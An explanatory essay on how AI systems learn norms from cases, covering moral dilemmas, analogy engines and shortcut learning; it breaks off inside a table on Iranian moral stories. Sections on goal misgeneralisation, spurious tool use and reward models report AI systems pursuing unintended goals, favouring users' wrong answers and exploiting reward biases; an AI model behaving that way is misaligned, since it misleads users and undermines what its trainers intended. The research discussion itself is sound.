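# How AI systems learn norms from examples without relying on surface features

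## Norms, cases and two kinds of similarity

Norm learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to give machines a working grasp of what people require, allow and forbid. It is part of value learning, in which an AI system learns what people value from evidence such as examples, feedback or text instead of being programmed with it. Much of that evidence comes as cases. A case is a described situation with a verdict on what someone did or should do, and a story is a case told as a sequence of events. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, for example, the boy gives false alarms for fun and the villagers stop coming. The verdict comes in the ending, when a real wolf arrives and he loses the flock.

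In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the sheep, the hillside, the boy's age and the wording are surface features, properties that could change without changing the verdict. The fable also has a relational structure, the pattern of who does what to whom and what causes or prevents what, regardless of the particular people and things involved. Someone raises alarms he knows to be false, his hearers stop believing him, and so they ignore a true alarm. A night-shift engineer who reports invented faults to amuse himself is in the same position as the boy. A learner that has picked up the relations will judge the engineer as it judged the boy, while one that has picked up only the surface features will not, and may wrongly learn to disapprove of shepherds in general.

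### What a norm consists of

In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) treat a norm as a judgment that some behaviour is obligatory, optional (allowed but not required) or impermissible, often only in a particular context. Evidence does not always show which of the three applies. In an example from *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (2024), a visitor to a remote island hears that she doesn't have to wear shoes in public. She can conclude that wearing shoes is not obligatory there, but she cannot tell whether it is optional or impermissible.

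Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, break a complete norm, the ban on smoking in a house, into three parts: the behaviour is that a person smokes, the context is that this person is in a human residence, and the evaluation is "impermissible". Their formal version uses the same variable for the smoker and the person in the house, so a guest who smokes in the garden while his host sits indoors does not break the norm. Even this plain rule has some relational structure, because the smoker has to be inside the house, not just in the same scene as one.

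Their system adjusts its confidence in the evaluation as people's statements accumulate. It does not extend the ban on smoking in homes to coffee shops, which they leave to future work. Much of the difficulty of norm learning lies in making such extensions. Whether a coffee shop is relevantly like a house depends on why smoking in a house is wrong, and the behaviour, context and evaluation do not include that reason. It may be that the smoke harms other people in an enclosed room, or that the owner has not agreed to it.

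An earlier version of the scheme, described in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022), had a fourth part called prevalence, which is how often people actually behave in the given way. Olson and Forbus included it so that a system could distinguish what is normal from what is right. Their example is cheating, which is common but which few people would call permissible. A system that only watches people will learn what is common, so a case, in the sense used here, needs a verdict as well as a record of what somebody did.

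### Why teach norms by cases at all

Olson and Forbus, following a proposal by Malle, Bello and Scheutz, think that writing norms down by hand is infeasible, because norms shift and depend on context, and new situations keep calling for new ones. Exceptions make it harder still. Olson and colleagues imagine a woman, Karli, who tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says that it may tell her husband which prescriptions she is taking. After she has children, she says that it must share her health conditions with them. Nobody could reasonably have expected her to list those exceptions at the start. Her instructions also conflict, since telling her husband about a prescription is one way of sharing a medical record. Their order matters too, because if she had given the general ban last, it would sensibly be read as withdrawing the permissions.

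Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, also argue that firm rules can be brittle and contradict each other, while people still make consistent moral decisions. In their account of how people learn norms, adults tell children both that killing is wrong and why, and children learn right from wrong by examining what their culture's many stories have in common and where they differ. If people learn this way, a machine might too.

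These reasons are not equally strong. Norms can conflict however a system acquires them, from cases as well as from rules. Olson and colleagues use explicit logic to work out which of Karli's instructions prevails, so conflict alone is hardly a reason to reject rules, though whether learned structure could replace them remains in dispute. The argument from child development shows at most that creatures like us can learn from stories. Coverage is the more serious problem for rules, because a rule-writer has to foresee the exceptions, whereas someone who teaches by cases can add awkward cases as they turn up.

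A system could also use evidence other than cases. In *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, Olson and Forbus list instruction, observation, trial and error, and stories. Instruction has a clear advantage over a story because it names the behaviour and the context. "Do not smoke in a house" leaves the learner little to work out. If the learner instead hears a story about a woman who sends her brother outside for lighting a cigar in her parlour, it has to decide whether she objected to the cigar, the parlour or the brother.

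### Two bombs in a restaurant

Two scenarios that Blass and Forbus use to test a system that reasons by analogy show how badly a learner can go wrong by relying on surface features. In both, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In the patio scenario, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the thrown-guest scenario, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb, which would kill that guest and spare the nine. The restaurant, the bomb, the throwing and the number of lives lost and saved are the same, but people tend to accept the first action and reject the second.

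The scenarios come from a 2007 psychology experiment by Waldmann and Dieterich, reported in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*. They analysed the answers of 56 students at Göttingen, who rated whether a person should take the proposed action, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). Each student received dilemmas about a train, a bomb, a virus and a torpedo. The action always targeted the threat for roughly half the students, as when someone throws the bomb, and always targeted a victim for the rest. In all four dilemmas the students leaned towards acting on the threat and against acting on the victim, and the overall gap was large, at 1.71 standard deviations. These are average ratings, so they don't show how many students would have said yes.

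No student saw both versions. Waldmann and Dieterich had found in pilot work that seeing both made the resemblance obvious, and that people then applied their verdict on one to the other. People can therefore lose the intuition that separates the two scenarios when they see the resemblance.

We can compare the two bombs with a trolley case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one.

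| Pair of cases | Do they look alike? | Same usual verdict? | Same ground, on the double-effect account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patio and thrown guest | Yes: restaurant, bomb, nine guests in danger, one death | No: people accept the patio throw and reject throwing the guest | No: the death is a side effect on the patio and a means in the restaurant |
| Patio and trolley | No: a bomb among diners, a vehicle among workers | Yes: people accept both | Yes: both deaths are side effects of diverting the threat |
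| Thrown guest and trolley | No | No: people reject throwing the guest and accept the switch | No: a means in the restaurant, a side effect on the track |

A learner that knows only the patio scenario will see the thrown-guest case as a near-perfect match and wrongly apply the same verdict. The trolley case resembles the patio scenario less in every visible respect, but it would have been a better guide.

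Blass and Forbus note that the two bomb scenarios also share a good deal of structure. Their supplement, which translates the formal encoding into English, gives among the reasons for the patio verdict that both throwing the bomb and doing nothing violate a "protected value" (a prohibition on a kind of act, such as killing, that people hold to whatever the outcome); that the actor is directly responsible for the throw but not for doing nothing; that the throw prevents a bad outcome; and that the harm is not the means of preventing it. The reasons in the thrown-guest case have the same structure, except that the harm is the means. Relational similarity comes in degrees, and here the verdict depends on one relation among several.

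### Double effect, and the doubts about it

That relation is the subject of the principle of double effect, which holds that harm may be permissible as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but not as the means of preventing it. We can tell the two apart by asking whether the plan would still work without the victim. Throwing the bomb onto an empty patio would still save the nine, so the death there contributes nothing to the rescue, whereas the other plan requires a guest to throw.

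The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to defend killing in self-defence. The traditional form has four conditions: the act must be good in itself or at least indifferent; the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one; the good effect must not come about through the bad one; and the reason for allowing the harm must be grave enough. Under the last condition, a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine cannot excuse himself by saying that he merely foresaw the death.

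Blass and Forbus adopt double effect as the simplest and most comprehensive account of the verdicts they want to reproduce, and acknowledge that it has critics. They also observe that many people follow it without being able to state it. This modestly supports teaching by cases, since these people can still supply verdicts that fit the principle.

Waldmann and Dieterich doubt that the principle explains their own results. In a second experiment, they gave 123 students one of three versions of a train dilemma in which saving ten bus passengers would harm two others. When the train went to a side track and harmed the two as a side effect, the mean rating was 4.85. When the side track looped back, so that only the bus carrying the two could stop the train, the harm was a means to the rescue, but the rating was almost the same, at 4.74. When the action pushed that bus into the train's path, the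 rating fell to 3.73. They concluded that the point of intervention matters more than whether the harm is a means or a side effect, because people focus on whatever the action targets and give less weight to victims outside that focus.

A much larger survey partly restores the case for double effect. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% would switch the trolley, 72% would switch it onto a loop where the victim's body stops it, and 51% would push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. The order was the same in every country. Groups of about forty students could easily miss the small gap between the switch and the loop. The wider gap between the loop and the footbridge needs another explanation, which may be personal force, since only the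 footbridge requires the bystander to push someone. The visitors chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are less reliable than the order.

People's verdicts also vary. *Ok Google*, a paper on collecting psychological data through virtual assistants, summarises an earlier study by Hauser and colleagues in which 89% would divert a train and only 11% would push a man in front of it. That 11% is far below the 51% reported for much the same question. Blass and Forbus count the majority decision of the original participants as correct, which is a reasonable way to test a model of human judgment, but it makes the "right" answer depend on who took part.

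Philosophers have a different complaint, that the line between means and side effect is hard to draw. Strictly speaking, the rescuer in the thrown-guest scenario needs the guest's body over the bomb, not his death, so he might claim that he merely foresaw the death. But Shelly Kagan, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks we would certainly say that someone who shoves a soldier onto a grenade to save others intended the harm. Joshua Knobe's research also suggests that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The description "he used the guest as a means" may therefore sometimes restate the verdict instead of explaining it, and anyone who writes such descriptions into a learner's cases risks including the answer.

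The dispute matters less for norm learning than it might seem, at least at first. Whether the harm is a means, whether the action targets the threat or the victim, and whether the rescuer uses personal force are all matters of who does what to whom, and none of them depends on bombs or trolleys. But the patio, the thrown guest and the switch cannot show which of these relations a learner has picked up, because all three accounts fit all three cases. Distinguishing the accounts requires a case like the looped track.

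Anyone who teaches norms by cases must therefore keep the learner from matching new situations to old ones by their surface features. Even if that succeeds, it is unclear whether shared relational structure can replace explicit rules or whether people must still state some of them. Because such a learner has only its cases to go on, it also matters what it will learn when those cases are unrepresentative or when someone has chosen them to mislead it.

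## Why learners settle on surface features

Any finite set of cases fits many rules, because rules that agree on every case in the set can still differ on cases outside it. A hundred fables about shepherds who falsely cry wolf would fit the rules "shepherds do wrong" and "it is wrong to shout on hillsides" as well as they fit the norm against false alarms.

To tell such rules apart, the learner needs a disambiguating case, in which the intended norm and a rival rule based on surface features lead to different verdicts. The engineer who reports invented faults and a shepherd who raises an honest alarm are both disambiguating cases. Another story about a lying shepherd, however vivid, doesn't help because both rules lead to the same verdict.

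### How many disambiguating cases it takes

A simple probability calculation shows how much the disambiguating cases matter. Suppose the intended norm R and the surface rule S agree on all the training cases except k disambiguating ones. Each verdict has an independent probability e of being wrong. The learner's prior odds are L to 1 in favour of S, perhaps because shepherds are easier to spot than lies.

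Bayes' rule tells the learner to multiply its odds, case by case, by how much more probable one rule makes the verdict than the other does. Where the rules agree, they make the verdict equally probable and the odds stay put. On a disambiguating case whose verdict fits R, that verdict has probability 1 − e if R is the true norm and e if S is. After k such cases:

odds of R over S = (1/L) × ((1 − e)/e)^k

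With an error rate of 5%, each disambiguating case multiplies the odds for R by 19. If the learner starts at 1,000 to 1 for S, the odds change as follows.

| Disambiguating cases (k) | Odds, R against S | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 19 to 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 361 to 1,000 | 26.5% |
| 3 | 6,859 to 1,000 | 87.3% |

S is still ahead after two such cases, and R overtakes it with the third. With no such cases, the learner's prior determines which is ahead, whether the learner has seen a hundred examples of lying shepherds or a million.

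Five cases are enough to overcome even a strong prior of a million to one for S. Noise matters more, because if one verdict in five is wrong, each case multiplies the odds against S by only 4, and the learner needs five cases to overcome the original thousand to one. The formula also assumes that all k verdicts are right, since a wrong one counts for S and cancels a right one.

This model is idealised. Training a real neural network adjusts its many internal weights a little at a time to reduce its errors, rather than choosing between two finished rules, and the result may rely partly on R and partly on S. Still, as in the top row of the table, when no training case separates two rules, something other than the cases must determine which one the network learns.

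### Salience and order in a maze

Neural networks often settle on the wrong rule. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues described "shortcut learning", in which networks exploit features that merely accompany the right answer, often because those features are easier to learn. Shah and colleagues, and separately Langosco and colleagues, described "goal misgeneralisation", in which an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend.

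Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether one could predict an agent's unintended goal from its training. They trained agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent towards actions that earn reward. Each agent saw an image of a small maze and had to reach an object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it added 1 point, and every other move subtracted 0.1.

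A red cross is an ambiguous goal because "go to crosses" and "go to red things" earn the same reward in every training maze. None of these mazes is a disambiguating case, so k is zero. After training, Brown and Young put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Some pairs, such as a blue cross and a red ring, distinguish the two rules.

Three colours and four shapes gave twelve possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps, then trained copies of those agents on a second goal, which gave them 108 agents. Agents trained with a worthless distractor object in the maze brought the total to 298. They tested every agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had ever pursued for reward, so much of the test was out of distribution, meaning unlike the agents' training cases.

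The agents consistently favored some objects over others. Brown and Young scored the objects for each agent much as chess ratings score players. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did, but the balance depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross pursued crosses far more than red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond pursued red objects strongly and diamonds only weakly. Crosses were the most salient feature, meaning that they had the most influence on what an agent later pursued. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, was the least salient of the trained features.

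To explain the pattern, Brown and Young fitted a single model to all 298 agents. In this model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and training raises both until the goal is worth enough. Each feature has its own effective learning rate: 8.88 for crosses, 4.52 for red, 3.50 for diamonds and 1.59 for black, with smaller terms for features that the network partly confuses. For an agent that starts with no preferences, we can calculate from these numbers that training on a red cross attaches about 67% of the goal's value to the shape and 33% to the colour. With the same reward, the split is 44% to 56% for a red diamond and 87% to 13% for a black cross.

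Animal conditioning shows a similar pattern. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, an animal learns about a cue in proportion to the cue's salience and to the gap between what happens and what all the cues present led it to expect. If a loud tone and a dim light always precede food together, the animal learns mostly about the tone, an effect called overshadowing. In a related effect called blocking, an animal that has already learned that the tone means food learns very little about a light added later, because it already expects the food.

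Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model and predicts both effects. Each training update contains the factor 1 − τv, where v is the goal's current value and τ is a constant. As v approaches 1/τ, this factor approaches zero and learning stops, regardless of which feature supplied the value.

Their two-stage agents behaved accordingly. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up valuing crosses much less than an agent that trained only on the red cross, because the value it had already learned for red covered part of what the new goal required. By the arithmetic above, shape's share of the red cross's value falls from 67% to about 25%. Old values also persisted after they stopped bringing reward. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds.

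Better cases may not correct a surface rule later, because if the surface feature is still present in them and still predicts the verdict, it may keep the learner from picking up the norm. Training order was not the main influence overall, though. A version of the model that ignored order fitted almost as well, with an error of 0.153 against 0.151 for the version that included it, and strong order effects appeared only when the two goals shared a feature.

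The study has clear limits. Brown and Young used one kind of image network and one training algorithm, with one run for each agent, and earlier work had already found that such networks favour shape over colour. They also mention evidence that much longer training might weaken the effects. More importantly for norm learning, a red cross has no relational structure. The experiment explains how a network can come to rely on one feature rather than another when both fit the training, but it doesn't show that networks favour surface features over relations. That conclusion also requires relations to be less salient to the network, which the mazes did not test. This is plausible, since the word "bomb" appears in the text of a story, while "the death was the means of saving the others" has to be worked out from the sequence of events.

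### A language model that searches on cue

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, deliberately taught a language model a surface rule. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question. Depending on the run, the cue was a line resembling a web-index label, a tag reading "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between tags. During training, "search when the question is factual" and "search when the cue is present" therefore led to the same behavior.

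Yang and colleagues tested the model on mathematics problems, each with and without the cue. After training with the web-index label, the model's search rate on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was 0.9% without the label and 40.1% with it. On the harder DeepMath problems, the same label raised the search rate by 19.9 points and the answer-tag instruction raised it by 21.7. When they trained the model without any cue, adding one at test time raised the rate by at most 1.8 points.

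Checking only the answers could easily miss this. With the web-index label, the model got 83.0% of the GSM8K problems right, compared with 84.4% without it, because it could run a pointless search and still solve the problem. The training reward also depended only on the final answer. A case separates two rules only if the training signal differs between them, and here a needless search often didn't change the reward. After Yang and colleagues added a penalty for unnecessary tool calls, the habit almost disappeared.

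When Yang and colleagues attached code-like cues, such as the header of a programming notebook, to the mathematics problems, the model did not learn to run Python on factual questions in any comparable way. They suggest that the model has to become good at using a tool before it can associate a cue with that tool. During training, accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the mathematics problems hardly changed. When they moved the code-like cues to the factual questions, where the model was learning to search well, the cues raised searching by at most 3.5 points. In the formula, L therefore seems to depend on what the cue means to the model as well as on how easy it is to see.

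Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-tag cue went with searching. The cue raised searching on DeepMath by 21.7 points when the match was perfect, 12.1 when it held for 90% of the cued questions and 11.7 at 80%, but had no effect at 70%. Three good cases were enough for the idealised learner. In the 80% condition, if about 500 questions carried the cue, as in the main runs, about a hundred of them were mathematics problems, yet the model still learned the shortcut. This must be partly because the reward often failed to penalise it. The exact threshold is not reliable, since these figures come from one model with 7 billion parameters and one run of 30 training steps per condition.

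### Length and style in reward models

Yang and colleagues planted their cues deliberately, but reward models pick up surface features that nobody planted. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a language model. Each choice is an example that shows which response the rater judged better, but usually not why, and the better response may also be longer, tidier or more confident.

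*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem partly to how developers build reward models. They typically take an existing language model and add a single layer that converts its internal representation of a response into a score. That representation already carries information about length and tone, and nothing stops the new layer from using that information if it helps predict the raters' choices.

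More data of the same kind may not help. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that preference training comes to rely on a spurious feature. The winning responses may simply have more of it, as when raters tend to prefer longer answers. Or the feature may accompany a real merit, as when more careful answers also run longer, so that length helps predict which answer wins. Both depend on the make-up of the data rather than its quantity. With a larger sample, the idealised learner would stop relying on the spurious feature because it would see more cases where that feature and real merit diverge, but on this analysis preference training keeps giving the feature some weight. The result assumes that a response's score is a fixed weighted sum of features, which is only roughly true of a neural network.

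Researchers suspect that many surface features influence reward models' scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among them. Their influence is hard to measure because a longer answer may also be a better one, and score higher for that reason.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, dealt with this by holding correctness fixed. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they produced a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length, averaging about 477 words. They then checked how often each of five reward models scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually scored the correct answer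 higher when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward long answers and seem to have overcorrected, which can leave a model with a different surface rule.

Reward models also responded to tone. When Fein and colleagues prefixed the correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could otherwise get right, it favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. The reward models were also weakly sensitive to the writing styles of particular language models, with correlations averaging about 0.1.

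Some evidence suggests that length has a smaller effect. *PIKA* (2025) reports an analysis of 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each, in which the response the reward model chose was only 7.5% longer on average than the one it rejected. The longest candidate won 30.8% of the time, and length and score had a correlation of 0.31. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which seems right. But choosing at random would pick the longest of five only 20% of the time, and the analysis doesn't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for better answers that happened to be longer. A fairer test needs cases that separate the two. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test that uses pairs in which the human rater preferred the shorter response, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

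These features also overlap inside the models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that responses exploiting a reward model's bias toward length occupy nearly the same region of its internal representation as responses exploiting its bias toward agreement. Training a language model to exploit one bias also increased its exploitation of the other. A norm R competing with a single surface rule S is therefore too simple a picture for reward models, where several surface rules may support each other.

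The formula treats wrong verdicts as random slips, but human raters may themselves favour a longer answer or one that agrees with them. If they choose the flattering response over the correct one in more than half of the cases where the two differ, those cases support the surface rule on average, and collecting more of them strengthens the evidence for it.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for this personality tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem. Mentioning goblins happened to go with the playfulness that the training was meant to teach.

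The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. As these mentions became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other responses, although the reward applied only to Nerdy ones. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own outputs as training examples helped spread the habit. The company's account rests on internal data that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but its next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in the company's coding tool soon noticed the goblins, and OpenAI had to add a written instruction to limit them.

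## Comparing two cases by their relations

The networks and reward models above could use any features that predicted the verdict. An older line of research builds a preference for relations into how a learner compares cases. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed that an analogy aligns the relations of two cases, not their objects or attributes. For example, pupils who are told that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system should conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus as a planet revolves around the sun, not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

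In this theory, an attribute is a statement about one thing ("the sun is yellow"), and a relation connects two or more things ("the planet revolves around the sun"). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve. Some relations carry over to a second case better than others. The sun is heavier and hotter than a planet, but only the comparison of mass helps explain the atom. Gentner explains this with the systematicity principle, which says that a relation is more likely to carry over if it belongs to a connected system. Mass is connected to attraction, distance and motion, while heat is not.

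Gentner also distinguishes kinds of similarity. In an analogy, two cases share relations but few attributes, like the patio bomb and the trolley. In literal similarity they share both, and the two restaurant bombs come close to this. In a "mere appearance" match, such as a sunflower and the sun, they share only attributes.

### Aligning a bomb with a trolley

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a program, usually called SME, that implements the theory. SME compares a familiar case, the base, with a new one, the target. In the example below, the base is the patio case with its verdict, and the target is the trolley case without one. The example uses an invented encoding and only two of SME's scoring rules.

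Someone first has to write both cases as logical statements.

| Patio case (base) | Trolley case (target) |
|---|---|
| moves(rescuer, bomb) | moves(bystander, trolley) |
| kills(bomb, nine guests) | kills(trolley, five workers) |
| kills(bomb, patio guest) | kills(trolley, lone worker) |
| prevents(the move, the nine deaths) | prevents(the move, the five deaths) |
| side-effect(the move, the patio guest's death) | side-effect(the move, the lone worker's death) |
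| justifies(the prevention and the side effect, "moving the bomb is right") | (no verdict) |

SME then proposes local matches by pairing statements that use the same relation, along with the things that fill the same roles in them. The "moves" statement in one case can match only the "moves" statement in the other, which pairs the rescuer with the bystander and the bomb with the trolley. But each killing in the restaurant can match either killing on the tracks, so SME provisionally pairs the nine guests with both the five workers and the lone worker.

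Next, SME combines local matches into the largest consistent sets. Each thing may correspond to only one other thing, and two statements may match only if their parts also match. This produces two sets here, a straight reading that pairs the nine guests with the five workers and the patio guest with the lone worker, and a crossed reading that swaps them. The crossed reading cannot include the match between the two "prevents" statements, because the move prevents the nine deaths in one case and the five deaths in the other. It cannot include the "side-effect" match for a similar reason.

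SME scores the readings by giving each pair of matching statements 0.5 and passing 80% of a pair's score down to the pairs that make up its parts. Support from several sources combines as independent probabilities would. For example, the match between the nine deaths and the five deaths starts with 0.5 and receives 0.4 from "prevents", so its score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7.

| Matched pair | Straight reading | Crossed reading |
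|---|---|---|
| prevents / prevents | 0.50 | – |
| side-effect / side-effect | 0.50 | – |
| moves / moves | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| nine deaths / five deaths | 0.70 | – |
| patio guest's death / lone worker's death | 0.70 | – |
| nine deaths / lone worker's death | – | 0.50 |
| patio guest's death / five deaths | – | 0.50 |
| rescuer / bystander | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| bomb / trolley | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| nine guests / five workers | 0.56 | – |
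| patio guest / lone worker | 0.56 | – |
| nine guests / lone worker | – | 0.40 |
| patio guest / five workers | – | 0.40 |
| **Total** | **6.0** | **4.3** |

The straight reading scores highest because the relations "prevents" and "side-effect" connect its matches, even though the encoding doesn't record that nine and five are each the larger number in their case. SME implements systematicity by passing scores down from these relations to the matches beneath them.

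Finally, SME searches the base for statements that connect to the matched structure but have no counterpart in the target. Here it finds "justifies" and copies it across, replacing each thing with its partner. This produces the candidate inference that moving the trolley is right because it prevents five deaths and the lone worker's death is a side effect. Falkenhainer and colleagues stress that such an inference is only a surmise. SME contains no knowledge of trolleys, or even of logic, so something else has to check the result.

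The verdict doesn't transfer when the target is instead the case of the thrown guest, even though both cases are set in a restaurant. In that case the rescuer moves a guest while the bomb does the killing, whereas in the patio case the bomb is both the thing moved and the thing that kills. To match the two "prevents" statements, SME would have to pair the patio bomb with both the guest and the other bomb, which the one-to-one rule forbids. The best remaining alignment suggests only that moving the bomb would be right, which doesn't answer whether throwing the guest would be.

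This success depends heavily on the encoding. In the reasons that Blass and Forbus attach to their solved cases, each choice is a single object with properties such as "prevents a bad outcome". These reasons align well across the two bombs because they leave out what the rescuer throws. The trolley example depends on the encoding just as much. The encoder did part of the abstraction by writing "moves" for both the bomb and the trolley. If the encoder had written "throws" for the bomb and "switches" for the trolley, the two acts would not match, and neither would the "prevents" and "side-effect" statements that contain them.

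Falkenhainer and colleagues recognised the danger of tailoring descriptions to get the desired match. They kept a standard vocabulary across their experiments and tested SME on descriptions generated by other programs. They also tested SME without its requirement that matched relations be identical. In their standard example, which compares water flow with heat flow, SME normally finds three readings, scored 5.99, 3.94 and 2.44 in the technical-report version of *The Structure-Mapping Engine*. Without the requirement, it found 26, four of which tied for the highest score.

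### Finding a case to compare

Aligning two cases is of little use if the learner has picked the wrong case. Running SME on every case in a large memory would take too long, so Forbus, Gentner and Law designed a two-stage retrieval program called MAC/FAC. In the first stage, as Blass and Forbus describe it, the program counts how often each predicate (an attribute or relation) occurs in each case. It then compares two cases by multiplying their counts for each predicate and adding up the results, which gives the dot product.

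Suppose the new case is the thrown guest, and memory contains the patio case and the footbridge case, in which a bystander pushes a large man into a trolley's path. On the double-effect account, the footbridge case is the better precedent because the death in it is a means to the rescue, as it is in the new case.

| Predicate | Thrown guest (new) | Patio | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| bomb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
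| restaurant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| guest | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| trolley, footbridge, worker, large man | 0 each | 0 each | 1 each |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| kills | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| prevents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| side-effect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| means | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Dot product with the new case** | | **12** | **7** |

The patio case scores much higher. The counts include relations but not how they connect, so "the bomb kills the guest" and "the guest kills the bomb" have identical counts at this stage.

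At most three cases go on to the second stage, and fewer if the runners-up score too far below the best. SME then aligns each of them with the new case. The footbridge case could easily be left out, particularly if memory also holds other stories about bombs in restaurants. SME would then never compare it with the thrown guest, however well the two would have aligned.

### What people recall and what they trust

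MAC/FAC uses a fast search that relies on appearances because it is meant to model people. The usual reference for the human evidence is a 1993 paper by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, which separates how easily a story comes to mind from how sound an inference from it seems. Falkenhainer and colleagues had already described experiments of this kind in 1989. In these experiments, participants read a large set of short stories. In a later session they read new stories, each resembling an old one in a particular way, and tried to recall the originals. They then judged how soundly one could reason from one story in each pair to the other.

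In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses. Karla realises that he wants feathers for his arrows and offers him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A new story with the same relations is about a small country, Zerdia. A neighbour's missile attack on Zerdia fails, Zerdia offers to sell the neighbour some of its computers, and the neighbour promises never to attack again. Another new story keeps the bird and the feathers but changes the plot. An eagle gives a sportsman some of her tail feathers, and he shoots her with a bolt fitted with them.

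People were more likely to recall the original story after reading one that only looked like it, such as the one about the eagle, than after reading a true analogy. But when they had both stories in front of them, they judged the true analogies to be sounder.

SME reproduced both patterns on five sets of stories. With its analogy rules, it scored the country story at 22.4 against Karla and the eagle story at 16.8. With rules that match only attributes and simple relations, the eagle story scored higher, at 7.7 to 6.4. The second comparison is weaker evidence because SME did not have to find Karla in a large memory. As Falkenhainer and colleagues acknowledge, SME measured only the surface overlap that they thought was responsible for recall.

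The pattern also has exceptions. Experts in a field recall structurally similar cases more readily, and so do novices who have already compared the original story with another like it. In the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) reports that researchers later disputed the general claims that people recall analogies poorly.

### Stories people already know

Moral stories might be an exception, since people hear them many times. Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making*, asked 199 Iranians to list the moral stories of their culture and built two experiments on well-known ones. In the first story, the champion wrestler Pourya Vali overhears his opponent's mother praying that her son will win and buy a house with the prize money, so he loses on purpose. In the second, a boy called Hossein sacrifices himself to destroy an Iraqi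 tank and stop an attack.

No participant read the original story. In the wrestling experiment, 364 Iranians and 48 American students each read one altered version and said what its hero should do. There were four versions:

- The surface version replaced wrestling with ping-pong and the mosque with a walk outside the stadium, and the son needed the money to get married.
- The structure version kept the wrestling and the mosque, but the mother wanted expensive new clothes for herself.
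- A third version made both changes.
- A fourth altered the value at stake by swapping the roles, so that the hero was the challenger and the mother prayed for her son to keep his title.

The tank experiment used the same design. In its structure version, the boy had another option, because warning his commander would bring a strike on the tanks. The table shows how many chose the sacrifice.

| What changed | Wrestler: Iranians | Wrestler: Americans | Tank: Iranians | Tank: Americans |
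|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 83% | 7% | 50% | 33% |
| Structure | 65% | 0% | 32% | 17% |
| Both | 82% | 0% | 45% | 25% |
| Value at stake | 68% | 0% | 30% | 22% |

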